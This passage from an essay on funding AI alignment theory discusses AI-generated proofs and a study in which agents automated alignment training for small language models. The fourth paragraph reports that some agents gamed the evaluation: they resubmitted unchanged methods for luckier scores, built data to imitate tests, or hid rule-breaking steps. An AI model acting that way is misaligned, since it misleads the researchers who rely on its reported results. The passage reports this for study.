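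These results weaken one sign funders could use. One of the 2016 reviewers remarked on how few people could have started the HOL project. When a hard theorem took years of an expert's life, that was evidence that a capable person thought the question worth the time. A proof from a model that can attempt thousands of problems provides no such evidence. Some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suspected that the model had posed them itself.

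Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Funders of theory could use similar records from the researchers they support. A list of definitions a researcher tried and rejected, with the reasons, would help a funder tell slow progress from none, and would take little effort to keep.

### When experiments become cheap

AI agents can now also do part of the experimental work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics processor and checked the score.

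For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{score before}}.$$

Chen and colleagues combined three to five such tests by a geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ shares. A method that closed 60% of the gap on each of four tests scored 0.6, while one that closed 90% on three and nothing on the fourth scored zero. This rewarded broad changes in behaviour over success on a single test. On all ten behaviours, the best method also improved results on another test that the agents never saw.

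The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw any result, and they could not edit the paper afterwards. This is a stricter standard than most tests of agent foundations meet, since researchers often interpret the data after the fact. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, while others built training data to imitate the test or hid a step that broke the rules.

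The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and could not test their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The costs are easier to compare. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and each person cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, excluding graphics processors, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

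Chen and colleagues chose these tasks because public tests already existed for them. They set aside problems that people find hard to supervise, including eliciting latent knowledge, which Wentworth's first graduate gave up. They also cite an argument that automated research is dangerous on such problems because people may not notice the agents' mistakes. So automation has greatly reduced the cost of the work that funders can judge most easily, but has helped less with work whose value nobody knows how to score. This gives funders who compare costs another reason to prefer measurable targets.

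But somebody still has to choose the targets. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should select or build the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine what the agents find. One of the ten behaviours was "power seeking", which the tests measured as covert or harmful actions that a model took for an unnecessary advantage. A small model that learns to avoid these actions may have lost the tendency that worries theorists, or only its most visible signs. Which it has lost depends on what power seeking is. That can't be determined from scores on the existing tests, and agent foundations is meant to clarify questions of this kind.

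If models can prove research-level theorems in a few hours, they could help with it and with the proposed monograph on coherence. A theorist could give them the whole list of coherence properties, ask for a proof or a counterexample for each pair, and check the answers in Lean. Twenty properties would give 380 questions of the form "does this one imply that one?", about half the number of manuscripts OpenAI released in a day. The theorist would still have to write the 20 definitions and decide which of them describes the systems people fear.
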